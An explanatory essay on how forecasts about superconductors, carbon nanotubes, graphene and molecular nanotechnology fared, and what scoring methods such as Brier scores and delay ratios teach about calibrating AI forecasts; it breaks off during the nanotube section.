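# What the track record of wonder-material forecasts teaches about calibrating AI predictions

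## The four technologies and how a forecast is scored

A wonder material is a material, or a proposed way of making materials, that people publicly expect to transform many industries because of its extreme properties. Four well-known cases are high-temperature superconductors, carbon nanotubes, graphene and molecular nanotechnology. Each was predicted to change industry within years or a few decades, and each fell short of its early dates. Similarly, a striking laboratory result in artificial intelligence (AI) often leads to a forecast of when AI will change the economy. The older forecasts have had time to come true or fail, so they can help us judge how far to trust such dates. The comparison is useful only if AI resembles the four cases, which people dispute, and if the old forecasts are scored fairly, which requires some method.

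### The four technologies

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance once it is cold enough. Physicists had known of the effect since 1911, but for 75 years every known superconductor had to be cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero, which in practice required liquid helium, a costly and awkward fluid. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found a ceramic that superconducted at a temperature 12°C above the old record of 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Within months other laboratories had passed 90 kelvin. Liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than helium, then became a workable coolant, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in its *Press release* (1987) on the pair's Nobel Prize. Time wrote in its May 1987 cover story, *Superconductors!*, that a handful of underground cables could in theory supply a large city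 with all its electricity. The Academy was more cautious and thought it "too early to predict" how far the applications would go.

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms, linked in hexagons and rolled into a tube a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Sumio Iijima of the Japanese company NEC reported the first ones in 1991, in *Helical microtubules of graphitic carbon*. They were needles made of two to about fifty tubes, one inside another. Single-walled tubes followed in 1993, according to NEC's *Carbon Nanotube* (2017). Some nanotubes conduct like metals and others like semiconductors, depending on how the sheet is rolled, but strength got most of the attention. A nanotube fibre would be 600 times as strong as a steel fibre of the same weight, according to Duke Today's *Smalley* (2001), an account of a lecture by the Rice University chemist Richard Smalley. He had shared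 a Nobel Prize for discovering a related carbon molecule. Smalley made the largest promises in an interview with Rotman (2001), *Wires of Wonder*, where he cheerfully placed elevators into space and the replacement of every power transmission cable in the world at the "lunatic fringe" of the subject.

Graphene is the same chicken wire left flat, a layer one atom thick. Pencil graphite is a stack of such layers, about three million to the millimetre. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, physicists at the University of Manchester, peeled flakes off graphite with sticky tape until some were down to one layer, and published the result in October 2004. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2010), written for the public when the two won the physics prize, calls graphene the thinnest and strongest material ever, as good an electrical conductor as copper and almost completely transparent. It anticipates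 transistors much faster than silicon ones, and satellites, aircraft and cars made of graphene composites. But it also says that most of these uses so far "exist only in our fantasies".

Molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, is a proposal for a machine. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in *Molecular Engineering* (1981) that learning to design proteins would open a path to devices with every atom in a chosen place. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* named the machine an assembler. According to the reissue, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an assembler would follow a program, bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern, and build more assemblers. Drexler compares the consequences to those of the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined, and expects them to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years".

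Nobody has built an assembler. The case for it starts from the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated molecules to order, and Drexler saw nothing in physics to forbid a more versatile machine. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US nanotechnology programme, accepted that the argument used sound science but found it hard to evaluate because so few of the key ideas had been tested by experiment. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and making it required tools that did not exist. The review also distinguished a material, such as a lump of brass, from a device, such as a brass door lock. Someone forecasting graphene in 2005 already had the material and was guessing about devices, while someone forecasting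 assemblers in 1986 had neither.

### From a measured property to a social effect

Most praise of a new material leaves out how far along it is. A promise is easier to judge when split into six stages, from a measured property to an effect on society. For example, we can assess the claim that graphene makes a bendable touch screen as of June 2015, when Scientific American's *Graphene* surveyed the field.

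| Stage | What has to have happened | Bendable graphene touch screen, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Someone has measured the property in a sample | Yes: graphene bends, conducts and is nearly transparent |
| Demonstration | One working sample or device exists in a laboratory | Yes: Samsung reportedly had a few prototypes |
| Repeatable production | A factory can turn it out cheaply, with a good yield (the share of output that meets specification) | No: good single-layer sheets cost too much to make in bulk |
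| Product on sale | A customer can buy it | No |
| Large market | Many customers prefer it to the incumbent, the product they already use | No |
| Social effect | Output, jobs or daily life change measurably | No |

The claim was true in two rows and false in four. Somebody could also have truthfully said that month that graphene was already in the shops, because the sports company Head had brought out a tennis racquet in 2013 with graphene mixed into the plastic of its shaft. A racquet doesn't need the large, defect-free sheet that a screen does, so the word "graphene" covered two products at different stages. Sceptics at the time pointed out that tennis racquets work perfectly well without graphene, which is a good reason not to treat a product on sale as evidence of a large market to come.

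Superconductors in 2005 are harder to classify. *High-Temperature Cuprate Superconductors Get to Work* (Malozemoff, Mannhart and Scalapino, 2005) reported successful trials of power cables in five countries, but no permanent cable in any grid. Meanwhile, about 4,000 superconducting filters were in use in American mobile-phone base stations, an application that Time's cover story had not mentioned. The filters count as a hit for the forecast "superconductors will find commercial uses", but not for a forecast about cables. A scorer has to decide which forecast is being tested before looking at the results, or nearly any outcome can be counted as a success.

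Engineers have long used a ladder of this kind. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* begin with "basic principles observed and reported", and a summary from the National Academies Press gives the tensile strength of a new fibre as an example. The figure of 600 times the strength of steel therefore belongs on the first of nine rungs. The top rung is hardware that has worked on a real mission. NASA can stop there because it is its own customer, but a promise to transform industry must also be judged on the last two rows of the table.

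### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is fully checkable when it has an event, a date and a probability. Very few of the old promises have all three. Smalley came closer than most in a lecture at Duke in April 2001, when he said nanotubes would find their way into flat-panel displays within five or ten years, "making bulky television sets a thing of the past". That gives an event and, roughly, a date, though the deadline could be 2006 or 2011. It also combines two events, the use of nanotubes in displays and the disappearance of bulky sets. Bulky sets did disappear, but liquid-crystal screens replaced them. Scoring the two events separately gives a clear answer on each and avoids an argument about partial credit.

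A month earlier Smalley had told Rotman much the same thing, but he said only "I won't be surprised" to see such displays on the market within a few years. That wording is nearly useless to a scorer because no outcome could contradict it. In 1987 Alan Schriesheim, director of Argonne National Laboratory, told Time that superconductors "could well be" to the 1980s what the transistor was to the 1950s, which has the same problem. Scorers can also mistake aims for predictions. Time reported that the Japanese physicist Yoshiro Saji hoped to finish a 100-ton ship driven by superconducting magnets within four years, and NEC has said that it will work toward practical use of a nanotube infrared sensor in 2026. Both aims have an event and a date, so it is fair to check them. But a person can sincerely aim at something while giving it a one-in-three chance, so a missed aim is weaker evidence of bad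 judgement than a missed prediction.

None of these statements has a probability attached. A scorer could read "will" as 90%, but that number would be the scorer's, not the forecaster's. We can therefore use the old record to measure how late the technologies were, but not, strictly, how overconfident the forecasters were.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single 70% forecast that fails is almost no evidence of poor calibration.

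The usual way to put a number on a probability forecast comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score for one forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability. Lower is better, and a set of forecasts gets the average. For a forecast of 80%:

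- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Squaring the error therefore makes stating one's true belief the best strategy. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to shade their numbers, and wrote that anyone who tried to beat it by announcing only certainties would be "fooling nobody but himself".

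A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example, a forecaster made ten forecasts and it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecaster scored about 0.10, and the gap between the two is the skill. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for rain and no rain, so the published figures are double these.) Saying 30% every time would also have been perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't have shown which days were more likely to be rainy, so good calibration is only part of what a user wants.

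Brier also checked the calibration of a longer run of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities were correlated with the observed frequencies, but the forecaster's scale was off, and Brier advised adjusting it. The same applies to AI forecasts. If a group's dates are informative but consistently early or late, correcting them is better than discarding them.

### Lateness, and events that have not happened yet

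Forecasts that lack probabilities can still be scored by counting how many came true. Fye and coworkers did this in 2013 for a large set of technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that they found a success rate of 38–39% for forecasts looking up to ten years ahead and 14% for those looking further. This method is simple, but it treats an event that came a year late the same as one that came forty years late, and that difference matters a great deal for planning.

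The delay ratio is the time an event took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time the forecast allowed. If a company promises a product in 5 years and it takes 15, the ratio is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. A ratio of 1 means the event happened exactly on time, and a ratio below 1 means it was early. When a forecast covers a short period, a small delay can produce a high ratio. A product promised in one year that takes three also gets a 3, though it is only two years late, so it is best to report the delay in years as well.

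If the product in the example still hasn't arrived after 20 years, we know only that its ratio exceeds 4. This is an open outcome, which statisticians call censored. Leaving such cases out until they have a final ratio is a bad mistake, because they are mostly the worst ones. For example, suppose five forecasts each predict an event in 5 years. Three of the events arrive, after 5, 10 and 15 years, and two still haven't arrived after 30. The three finished cases have ratios of 1, 2 and 3, with a median of 2. When the open cases are included as "more than 6", the median rises to 3. The average of all five is at least 3.6, but nobody can say how much higher it will go. The median is the safer summary here because it stays known as long as fewer than half the cases are open.

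The distortion is worse when the record is young, as much of the record on AI is. If a batch of forecasts made in 2023 predicted events for 2033, the only ones with a known delay ratio by the end of 2026 would be those whose events came early. Averaging only those would make the forecasters look much too cautious, whatever happens to the rest.

An open outcome isn't always a failure. In 1986 Drexler gave a window of ten to fifty years. By 2026 forty years have passed, so the ratio already exceeds 4 against the near end of the window. Against the far end it is only above 0.8, and the forecast has ten years left to run. A fair score includes both figures.

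### Capability and deployment

AI forecasts come in two kinds, and a single score for both would be misleading. A capability forecast predicts when an AI system will be able to do a stated task. A deployment forecast predicts when people will use that capability widely, or when it will change output, jobs or markets. Of the six stages, capability forecasts mostly concern demonstration, while deployment forecasts mostly concern the stages from product to social effect.

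Averaging the scores for a capability forecast and a deployment forecast can hide errors in both. Suppose someone predicts that within four years AI will draft commercial contracts as well as a junior lawyer, and that most law firms will use it to do so. The first prediction comes true after two years and the second after twelve, giving delay ratios of 0.5 and 3. The average of 1.75 suggests a forecaster who is somewhat too optimistic about everything, although this one was too pessimistic about the technology and far too optimistic about law firms. Correcting the next forecast by 1.75 would make the capability prediction worse and leave the deployment prediction still too early. The two predictions also need different evidence. A well-designed test can settle the capability question in an afternoon, while measuring deployment takes surveys and sales figures, which arrive late. The causes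 of delay differ too. Research difficulties hold up a capability, and price, regulation, habit and a good existing alternative can hold up its use for years after that.

The remarkable properties of superconductors, nanotubes and graphene were measured and published at the start, and the promises that failed were mostly about production and use. Their record is therefore closest to a record of deployment forecasts. It is still unknown whether anyone can build an assembler, so it is the only one of the four technologies that tests a capability forecast from the beginning.

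## High-temperature superconductors: the promises of 1987 and the results by 2026

Forecasts about high-temperature superconductors are unusually well documented. Journalists recorded the excited promises of 1987, and in 1990 an agency of the US Congress published more cautious forecasts with dates, so we can compare the two. The cautious forecasts were much more accurate. But they missed a market that the 1987 promises had included, magnets for nuclear fusion, and demand from that market eventually led factories that make superconducting tape to expand.

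### The promises

In March 1987 the American Physical Society held a special session on the new ceramic superconductors at its New York meeting. About 50 people spoke, and 2,000 physicists filled the room and the hallway until after 3 a.m. An attendee who later directed the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory recalls in Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise* that more than one speaker declared that the world had changed. Paul Grant, who then led a research group at IBM, says in Science News' *Little Big Wire* that with a microphone in your face, you can say "some things that, in retrospect, are pretty silly".

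Besides the cables that could supply a whole city, Time's May 1987 cover story listed hopes for magnetically levitated trains traveling at hundreds of miles per hour, practical electric cars, smaller and more powerful computers, and safer reactors running on fusion. A companion piece, *Trains That Can Levitate*, called the trains "a safe prediction". Time also reported that Ford had set up a study group to rethink the electric car and that Westinghouse engineers were working on superconducting generators that could double the usual output of 300 megawatts.

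The boldest number came from Arno Penzias of Bell Labs, who told Time that transition temperatures (below which materials superconduct) had risen fourfold in a year, and that if they did so again in the next year, superconductors would work at room temperature. This was an extrapolation and not quite a forecast. The arithmetic is right, since four times 93 kelvin is 372 and a warm room is about 300. But 18 years later, Malozemoff and colleagues gave the record as 135 kelvin, a rise of less than 50%. People have kept hoping for room-temperature superconductors despite many disappointments since, including the Korean material LK-99 in 2023.

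Time also reported that the new ceramics could carry only about a hundredth of the current that older superconductors could, and that they broke like dinner plates. Osamu Horigami, a chief researcher at Toshiba, thought a fully reliable wire or magnet "could take another five years". Robb, a research executive at General Electric, said that high currents at high temperatures would need a second invention, and gave even odds that anyone would ever make it.

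Robb's forecast is one of the very few in the record that gave a probability. If we count the coated tape described below, somebody did make the invention, so Robb's Brier score is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. It would have been the same if nobody had. The forecast also had no deadline, so it could never have failed outright. Still, it conveyed real doubt about the outcome, which the rest of the cover story mostly didn't.

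Two of the 1987 promises came true without the new superconductors. Practical electric cars arrived with lithium batteries, and the magnetic levitation line that opened in Shanghai in the early 2000s uses ordinary electromagnets. A Japanese foundation also sailed a ship driven by superconducting magnets, the *Yamato 1*, in 1992, but those magnets were the older kind cooled by liquid helium.

### The forecasts of 1990, one by one

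The sober forecasts are in *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (1990), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a since-abolished agency that advised Congress on technology. Its staff relied on reviews published by others and did no engineering analysis of their own for the forecasts. For each of seven sectors of the economy, they asked what the new ceramics would add to the helium-cooled superconductors already on the market.

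The table shows scores for the main forecasts. The delay ratios use April 1990 as the starting date, and where the Office gave a range of years, the table shows a ratio for each end of the range.

| Forecast of April 1990 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensors and simple microwave devices on sale within 5 years: "a realistic possibility" | Sensors were on sale in the early 1990s; microwave filters had followed by about 2000 | Right for sensors (ratio below 1), perhaps a little early for filters |
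| Greatest impact in 5 to 10 years: electronics, communications, defence and space | About 4,000 filters in American phone masts by 2005 | Right sector, small market; ratio at most 3 (near end) or 1.5 (far end) |
| Various medical and industrial uses possible in 10 to 15 years | By 2005, sensors for heart signals and for finding minerals; hospital scanners stayed with helium | Partly right |
| Power, transport and particle physics after more than 15 years, if at all | No permanent power cable in any grid by 2005; a few short ones since | Right |
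| Wide commercial use in 10 to 20 years | Not yet, at the end of 2026 | Too early; ratio above 3.7 (near end) and 1.8 (far end) |
| Older superconductors the only realistic choice for high-field magnets, levitated trains and generators "in the foreseeable future" | True for nearly three decades, then false for the strongest magnets | Right for a long time; no date to test |
| No change to the outlook for fusion | Fusion companies became the main source of demand for tape | Wrong |

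The Office's forecast in the fifth row, that it would be 10 to 20 years before the materials "could be widely used", was correct if read as a minimum. Most readers in Congress would have taken it as an estimate, which was far too early.

The agency arrived at 10 to 20 years because helium-cooled superconductors had taken roughly that long to get from the laboratory to commercial products. This is forecasting from a reference class, the set of past cases that a new case resembles, but here the set has only one member. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Practical helium-cooled materials appeared around 1960 and reached hospital scanners in the early 1980s, about 20 years later. An appendix to the same report starts instead from 1911, when the Leiden laboratory discovered superconductivity. It counts 50 years from then to the first practical conductors and another 20 before they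 left the laboratory, and says that on this basis the new ceramics might take decades.

In 1990 nobody could make a long, strong wire from the ceramics, so they were at the stage the older materials had reached before 1960. The main forecast counted its 10 to 20 years from the wrong event. Good wire was on sale in kilometre lengths by 2005, and counting from then gives 2015 to 2025. This estimate is rough and made in hindsight, but it's much closer to when demand took off.

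The Office's best forecasts were about what the new materials would not change. For example, magnets and refrigeration make up 1 or 2% of the cost of a levitated train system, while the guideway makes up 60 to 90%, so even a perfect superconductor would barely change the price of the railway. Likewise, switching a hospital scanner to high-temperature magnets would save about $10 on a $700 scan. Both calculations need only a cost breakdown and some division, and anyone could have done them in 1987.

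### What the companies expected

In late 1988 and early 1989, the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed companies in the United States with the National Science Foundation and in Japan with an industry consortium. It found 217 American and 71 Japanese firms doing research on low- or high-temperature superconductors, and asked them when their first high-temperature product would reach the market. The average answer was 1992 in the United States and 2000 in Japan. The Japanese firms gave later dates in every product category, even though they were spending more of their own money on the research, about $107 million in 1988 compared with $74 million for the American firms.

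The agency suspected that pressure on managers explained why the American date was eight years earlier, even though both groups had the same materials and read the same journals. One researcher spoke of having to "show results within 3 to 5 years", and the American average of 1992 was four or five years after most of the programmes began. Small American firms, which depended most on impatient investors, expected a product by 1990, three years before the larger ones. The agency acknowledged that small firms might instead be more inventive. But if its suspicion is right, the American average is better evidence of when funding would run out than of when the wire would work.

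The survey is hard to score because a "first product" could be a jar of ceramic powder, which is not difficult to sell. A harder test is the world's first commercial order for high-temperature superconducting power equipment. According to Malozemoff and colleagues, the Tennessee Valley Authority had placed that order by April 2005, for five machines that steady a grid's voltage, on the condition that a prototype worked. That was about 16 years after the survey, which gives a delay ratio of about 4 against the American average and 1.4 against the Japanese one. The gap between the ratios is informative, although both are unfair to the firms, which expected power equipment to come later than powders.

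### Why a high transition temperature did not make a wire

A superconductor stops superconducting if it gets too warm, carries too much current or sits in too strong a magnetic field. These limits interact, so a material just below its transition temperature can carry hardly any current, and engineers prefer to run it at half that temperature or less. By this rule, which the Office of Technology Assessment explained, a wire for use in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin ought to have a transition temperature of about 150 kelvin, higher than that of any material then known. The famous ceramic, with a transition temperature of 93 kelvin, ought to run below about 46 kelvin. Liquid nitrogen was therefore cold enough for tabletop demonstrations but too warm for the most demanding machines.

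There were three further obstacles, and they come in the order in which a wire-maker would meet them.

**The material is brittle.** A motor or magnet needs wire wound into a coil. When current flows, the magnetic field pushes the coil outwards and stretches the wire, and ceramics crack under tension. Brittleness had already limited the use of an older superconductor, niobium-tin. It works at higher temperatures, carries more current and tolerates stronger magnetic fields than niobium-titanium, but niobium-titanium became the standard material for magnets because niobium-tin is brittle.

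**Current passes poorly between grains.** Fired ceramic is made of small crystals, called grains, that point in different directions. In these materials the current runs mainly along flat sheets of copper and oxygen atoms. Where two grains meet at an angle, the sheets don't line up, and the current that can cross falls exponentially as the angle grows. Physics World's *Industry warms to superconductors*, from about 2000, explained that the superconducting state also extends less than 2 nanometres across a gap, and less than 0.2 nanometres at right angles to the sheets. Even an atom-sized flaw at the boundary reduces the current. Lubkin's *Power Applications of High-Temperature Superconductors* describes the result as strong regions separated by weak interfaces, and these weak links limit the current in the whole wire. A metre of wire can therefore be useless even if a tiny perfect crystal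 of the same material performs superbly.

A strong magnetic field enters these materials as a lattice of thin threads called vortices, each with current circling it. The current in the wire pushes the vortices sideways, and if they move, they use up energy, which gives the superconductor electrical resistance. Defects in the crystal can hold the vortices in place, which physicists call pinning. At 4 kelvin there is too little heat to shake a pinned vortex loose, but at 77 kelvin, which allows a cheaper coolant, there is often enough. Researchers had needed 20 years to learn how to pin vortices well in the older materials, where the problem was easier.

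None of this was secret. In 1990 the best short wires carried some tens of thousands of amps per square centimetre at 77 kelvin, and the current dropped in a magnetic field. A compact generator needed about 100,000 in a field of 5 tesla. (A fridge magnet has a field of about 0.01 tesla.)

### Silver wire, then coated tape

The first wire that worked used a different ceramic, made of bismuth, strontium, calcium, copper and oxygen. Makers pack its powder into a silver tube, draw the tube down to about a millimetre wide, bundle many of these wires together, draw them again, roll the bundle flat and bake it. The crystals slip along a weakly bonded double layer of bismuth oxide, like the sheets in mica, so rolling gradually turns the grains to face the same way. Current can then cross the boundaries between them, and silver filled with fine ceramic threads bends well enough to wind into coils.

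But the same double layer holds the copper-oxygen sheets far apart, which lets a magnetic field disrupt the current. The material superconducts up to 109 kelvin, but motors wound with it had to run below 35 kelvin, according to Physics World. The process also took up to a week and used a lot of silver.

The yttrium ceramic with the 93-kelvin transition tolerates a field about a hundred times stronger, but rolling doesn't align its grains. Manufacturers instead grow it as a thin film on a flexible metal strip. The crystals in the metal, or in an oxide layer on top of it, are lined up in advance. Each superconductor crystal grows in the same direction as the one beneath it, so the grains of the finished film are nearly parallel. The film is also thin enough to bend with the strip without cracking. Small irregularities built into the coating hold the vortices, as researchers at Oak Ridge National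 Laboratory showed with a prototype described in Science News' *Cool Wire*.

This solved much of the problem on a short sample. By about 2000, short pieces of coated tape had carried 10 million amps per square centimetre, a hundred times the generator target, though that target was for use in a strong field. Long tape was harder to make because the film grows from vapour in a vacuum chamber, on top of several other layers that must each keep the alignment. Physics World called the process "prohibitively slow". Soon afterwards, Weiss reported in Science News that the yttrium wire was expected to be cheaper and better than the silver kind, but that nobody could yet make it in practical lengths. One laboratory replaced a single layer, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, to save processing time, and most of the work since has consisted of similarly small improvements. A fault anywhere along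 a kilometre of tape limits the current the whole length can carry, so yield matters as much as speed.

In March 1997, 9.8 years after Horigami's May 1987 forecast of five years, a high-temperature magnet began work in a carbon-dating accelerator in New Zealand. Physics World described it as probably the first large, fully operational use of the materials. That gives a delay ratio of about 2. The magnet was still running nearly three years later, and if "complete confidence", the phrase Horigami used, also requires that period of reliable running, the ratio is about 2.5. This is not bad for a forecast made two months after the New York meeting by someone whose own laboratory was competing in the field.

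### Prices, and what the competition did

Engineers compare conductors by the price per kiloampere-metre, the cost of enough wire to carry 1,000 amps over one metre. In the 1990s silver-based high-temperature wire cost around $1,500 on this measure, split about equally between raw materials, mechanical work and heat treatment. By about 2000 American Superconductor, a Massachusetts manufacturer, had announced a price of $300 for this wire and was aiming for $50. All three figures come from Physics World. In 2005 Malozemoff and colleagues, one of whom was the company's chief technical officer, hoped that mass-produced coated tape would match or beat the price of copper.

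A fivefold fall in price in a few years is impressive, but the wire was competing with much cheaper superconductors, niobium-titanium and niobium-tin, which cost about a sixteenth as much as copper on the same measure. They needed helium, so buyers had to weigh their lower price against the new wire's easier cooling. Hospital scanners used the cheaper wire because cooling is a small part of their cost. A price per kiloampere-metre also means little without a temperature and a magnetic field. The same tape carries far more current at 20 kelvin than at 77, so it costs much less by this measure when colder, which turned out to matter a great deal for fusion.

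The older superconductors were improving too. Work by the University of Wisconsin and industry greatly raised the performance of niobium-titanium between 1981 and 1988, and refrigerators became more reliable. Pessimists had also been wrong about superconductors. The Office of Technology Assessment recalled that as late as 1982, experts predicted superconducting magnets would be too costly and unreliable for MRI scanners. By 1990, such magnets had more than 95% of that market.

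Cables were the one large power application where nitrogen cooling clearly helped. The Office cited an estimate that a helium-cooled line would be economical only above about 5,000 megavolt-amperes, more than most utilities could use, whereas a nitrogen-cooled line might be economical at 500. But copper cables were already in the ground, American demand for new lines was low, and underground cable made up only 1% of the network because it cost ten times as much as overhead line. The potential energy saving was also smaller than the cover story had suggested. Time had said that lines lose up to 20% of the energy sent through them, but the Office put the average at 4%, and refrigerating a superconducting cable uses some of the energy saved.

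By 2000 the argument for cables had changed to saving space. A superconducting cable can carry two to ten times the power of a copper one of the same size, which helps a city whose ducts are full. This revived the forecasts. Physics World cited a study giving superconducting cables 56% of the underground market within ten years of the first commercial sale. Because the ten years start only with that sale, a delay in making it can't make the forecast late. The same article expected sales of a 5,000-horsepower motor in 2001. The first commercial order for any power equipment came in about 2005 and was not for a motor, so the motor's delay ratio was already above 2.5 by then.

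In April 2005, the first permanent superconducting cable was forecast to join the Long Island grid in early 2006. It went live in April 2008. The project was only two years late, but its delay ratio was about 3 because the forecast looked only about a year ahead. Cities including Essen and Shanghai have since installed short cables that work, but copper still carries nearly all the world's electricity.

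### Fusion

In the common doughnut-shaped fusion reactor, magnets hold a gas far hotter than the sun's core away from the walls. The power produced per unit of volume rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times (2⁴) the power. A reactor with stronger magnets can therefore be much smaller and, its backers hope, cheaper.

The Office of Technology Assessment did not foresee this demand from fusion companies. It reasoned that refrigeration was less than 1% of the cost of building a fusion plant, so a superconductor that needed less of it would change nothing. The calculation was correct, and the same reasoning worked well for trains. But the Office assumed that the new material would replace the old one in the same role, at a higher temperature. Fusion companies wanted to keep it cold and make stronger magnetic fields. At around 20 kelvin,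 coated tape carries large currents in fields that would stop niobium-titanium from superconducting. Scientific American puts the limit at about 10 tesla for niobium-titanium magnets, 24 for niobium-tin, and a theoretical 100 for coated tape. The Office came close to this idea elsewhere in its report. It noted that there might be real opportunities at 20 to 30 kelvin, where the older superconductors offered no competition, and that people had perhaps made too much of 77 kelvin.

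In September 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a large magnet with the university and reached 20 tesla. The magnet contained about 270 km of superconducting tape. The company's demonstration reactor, SPARC, needs something like 10,000 km. That was several years of world output, since the world's makers could then produce perhaps a few thousand kilometres a year.

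Commonwealth Fusion Systems has ordered tape from Fujikura, a Japanese cable-maker, and Shanghai Superconductor plans to reach 15,000 km a year, enough for one and a half SPARCs. The order shows that a customer is willing to pay, while the planned capacity is only what a manufacturer hopes to be able to make. Neither shows how much tape will be delivered, which depends on whether machines are installed, how many hours they run and how much of the tape passes inspection. Makers also count kilometres differently. A kilometre of strip 12 mm wide can be reported as one kilometre or, once slit into 4 mm tapes, as three. The 15,000 km should therefore be recorded as a target whose outcome is not yet known.

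On the six-stage ladder, coated tape has reached repeatable production and products on sale. Whether it has a large market is debatable, because most of the demand comes from a few fusion companies that are funded by investors and have never sold electricity. If their reactors disappoint, the new tape factories will have few other customers of that size. The tape has had no measurable effect on society so far.

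Demand from fusion could still make coated tape ready for other uses even if fusion itself fails, as demand from particle accelerators did for the older superconducting wire. Until the mid-1980s, American makers of that wire depended almost entirely on government laboratories, which bought it for accelerators. Those orders paid for two decades of improvement, and the wire was ready when hospital scanners arrived.

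## Carbon nanotubes: production capacity that outran demand

Carbon nanotubes had no steady early demand like that from particle accelerators for superconducting wire, and between 2005 and 2011 manufacturers built factories faster than they found buyers. The best-documented case is Bayer, the German chemical company, which opened a large nanotube plant in 2010 and closed it in 2013. A mass market arrived about ten years later in batteries, where the tubes' most important property is that they conduct electricity.

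### The promises

Smalley's 2001 forecasts, of nanotube power cables and of flat-panel displays within five or ten years, were among the boldest. Others expected faster computers. Researchers in Delft had made a transistor from a single nanotube in 1998, and in about 2007 Chemistry World's *Bayer MaterialScience has opened a new carbon nanotube (CNT) production facility* mentioned hopes that nanotube circuits would let engineers keep shrinking computer chips. In 2014 IBM aimed to have nanotube transistors ready to replace silicon soon after 2020.

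The plastics industry hoped for a more ordinary use of nanotubes, as a powder that would improve plastic by the tonne. Phil Gschwend, an environmental chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Making Nanotubes Without Harming the Environment* that nanotubes would be "as pervasive as plastic". He was worried about pollution and had no commercial interest in them. Bayer, which hoped to sell them, planned a plant that would make 3,000 tonnes a year by 2011 or 2012, according to Plastics Technology's 2007 trade survey, *Carbon Nanotubes Lots of Potential--If the Price is Right*.

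Claims about the strength of carbon nanotubes ranged from 10 to 600 times that of steel. Plastics Technology gave 10 to 50, Process Engineering's *Bayer claims carbon nanotubes process advance* (2007) gave 60, and Smalley gave 600. Part of the difference comes from whether strength is compared by thickness or by weight, and with which steel. A tube weighs about a sixth as much as the same volume of steel, so one that is 50 times as strong for its thickness is 300 times as strong for its weight. Comparing it with a steel half as strong doubles that to 600.

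The promises also mixed up two products. Multi-walled tubes, the nested kind that Iijima reported, are fairly easy to grow, and in 2007 they cost $200 to $300 a kilogram in bulk. Single-walled tubes have better properties but cost 50 to 100 times as much at the time. The record strengths and the transistors came mainly from single-walled tubes, while the plans to produce thousands of tonnes were for multi-walled ones.

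### Why a strong tube does not make a strong cable

The strength figures are all for individual tubes. Nanotubes are typically 10 to 100 micrometres long, so a metre of fibre needs at least 10,000 of them end to end, and the load has to pass from each tube to its neighbours. In a fibre of pure nanotubes, only a weak attraction called the van der Waals force holds neighbouring tubes together. The same force holds the layers of graphite together, and a pencil writes because those layers slide apart easily. Under tension, the tubes in the fibre slip past each other long before they break.

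A short calculation shows how much strength this costs. Take a tube of length L and diameter d, and let τ be the grip of its neighbours per unit of surface. Each half of the tube has to pick up the whole load through its surface, so the highest stress the tube can reach before it slips is

stress = 2τL / d

If the tube is 10 nanometres across and 10 micrometres long, and the grip is 1 megapascal, the tube slips at 2 gigapascals, which is about the strength of stainless steel. If the tube could have carried 50 gigapascals before breaking, the fibre uses 4% of the tube's strength. A tube 25 times as long could in principle reach the full 50 gigapascals. But a tube breaks at its worst defect, and a longer tube is more likely to contain a defect, such as a missing atom.

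Composites should do better, since plastic can grip a nanotube harder than other nanotubes do, but the tubes clump. They tangle because they attract one another and are very long for their width. Plastics Technology reported that they look like steel-wool pads under a microscope. IDTechEx's *Dispersions Hold the Key for Carbon Nanotube Success* (2025) still treats spreading them evenly as critical to commercial success. The plastic also touches only the outermost wall of a multi-walled tube, and the inner walls can slide out like the sections of a telescope.

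Hyperion Catalysis, an American firm that was making nanotubes before Iijima's 1991 paper, called reinforced plastic the "holy grail". Its marketing director, Pat Collins, said in 2007 that nobody had yet made plastic bond well to the tubes without turning brittle. Hyperion was getting 20 to 25% more stiffness, but Collins thought 100 to 200% was possible. Nanocyl, a Belgian producer, added 0.5% of double-walled tubes to a carbon-fibre epoxy and gained 10 to 15% in stiffness and strength. Gains of that size are far short of what a space elevator would need, but they can sell sports equipment, and manufacturers put nanotubes into golf clubs, baseball bats, hockey sticks and the mast of a racing yacht.

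### Sorting tubes for computer chips

Transistors have to switch on and off, so they need semiconducting nanotubes, because metallic ones conduct all the time. Growth produces a mixture in which about a third of single-walled tubes are metallic. In 2007, the methods for separating the two types, such as spinning them in a liquid of graded density, were still used only in laboratories, according to Chemistry World.

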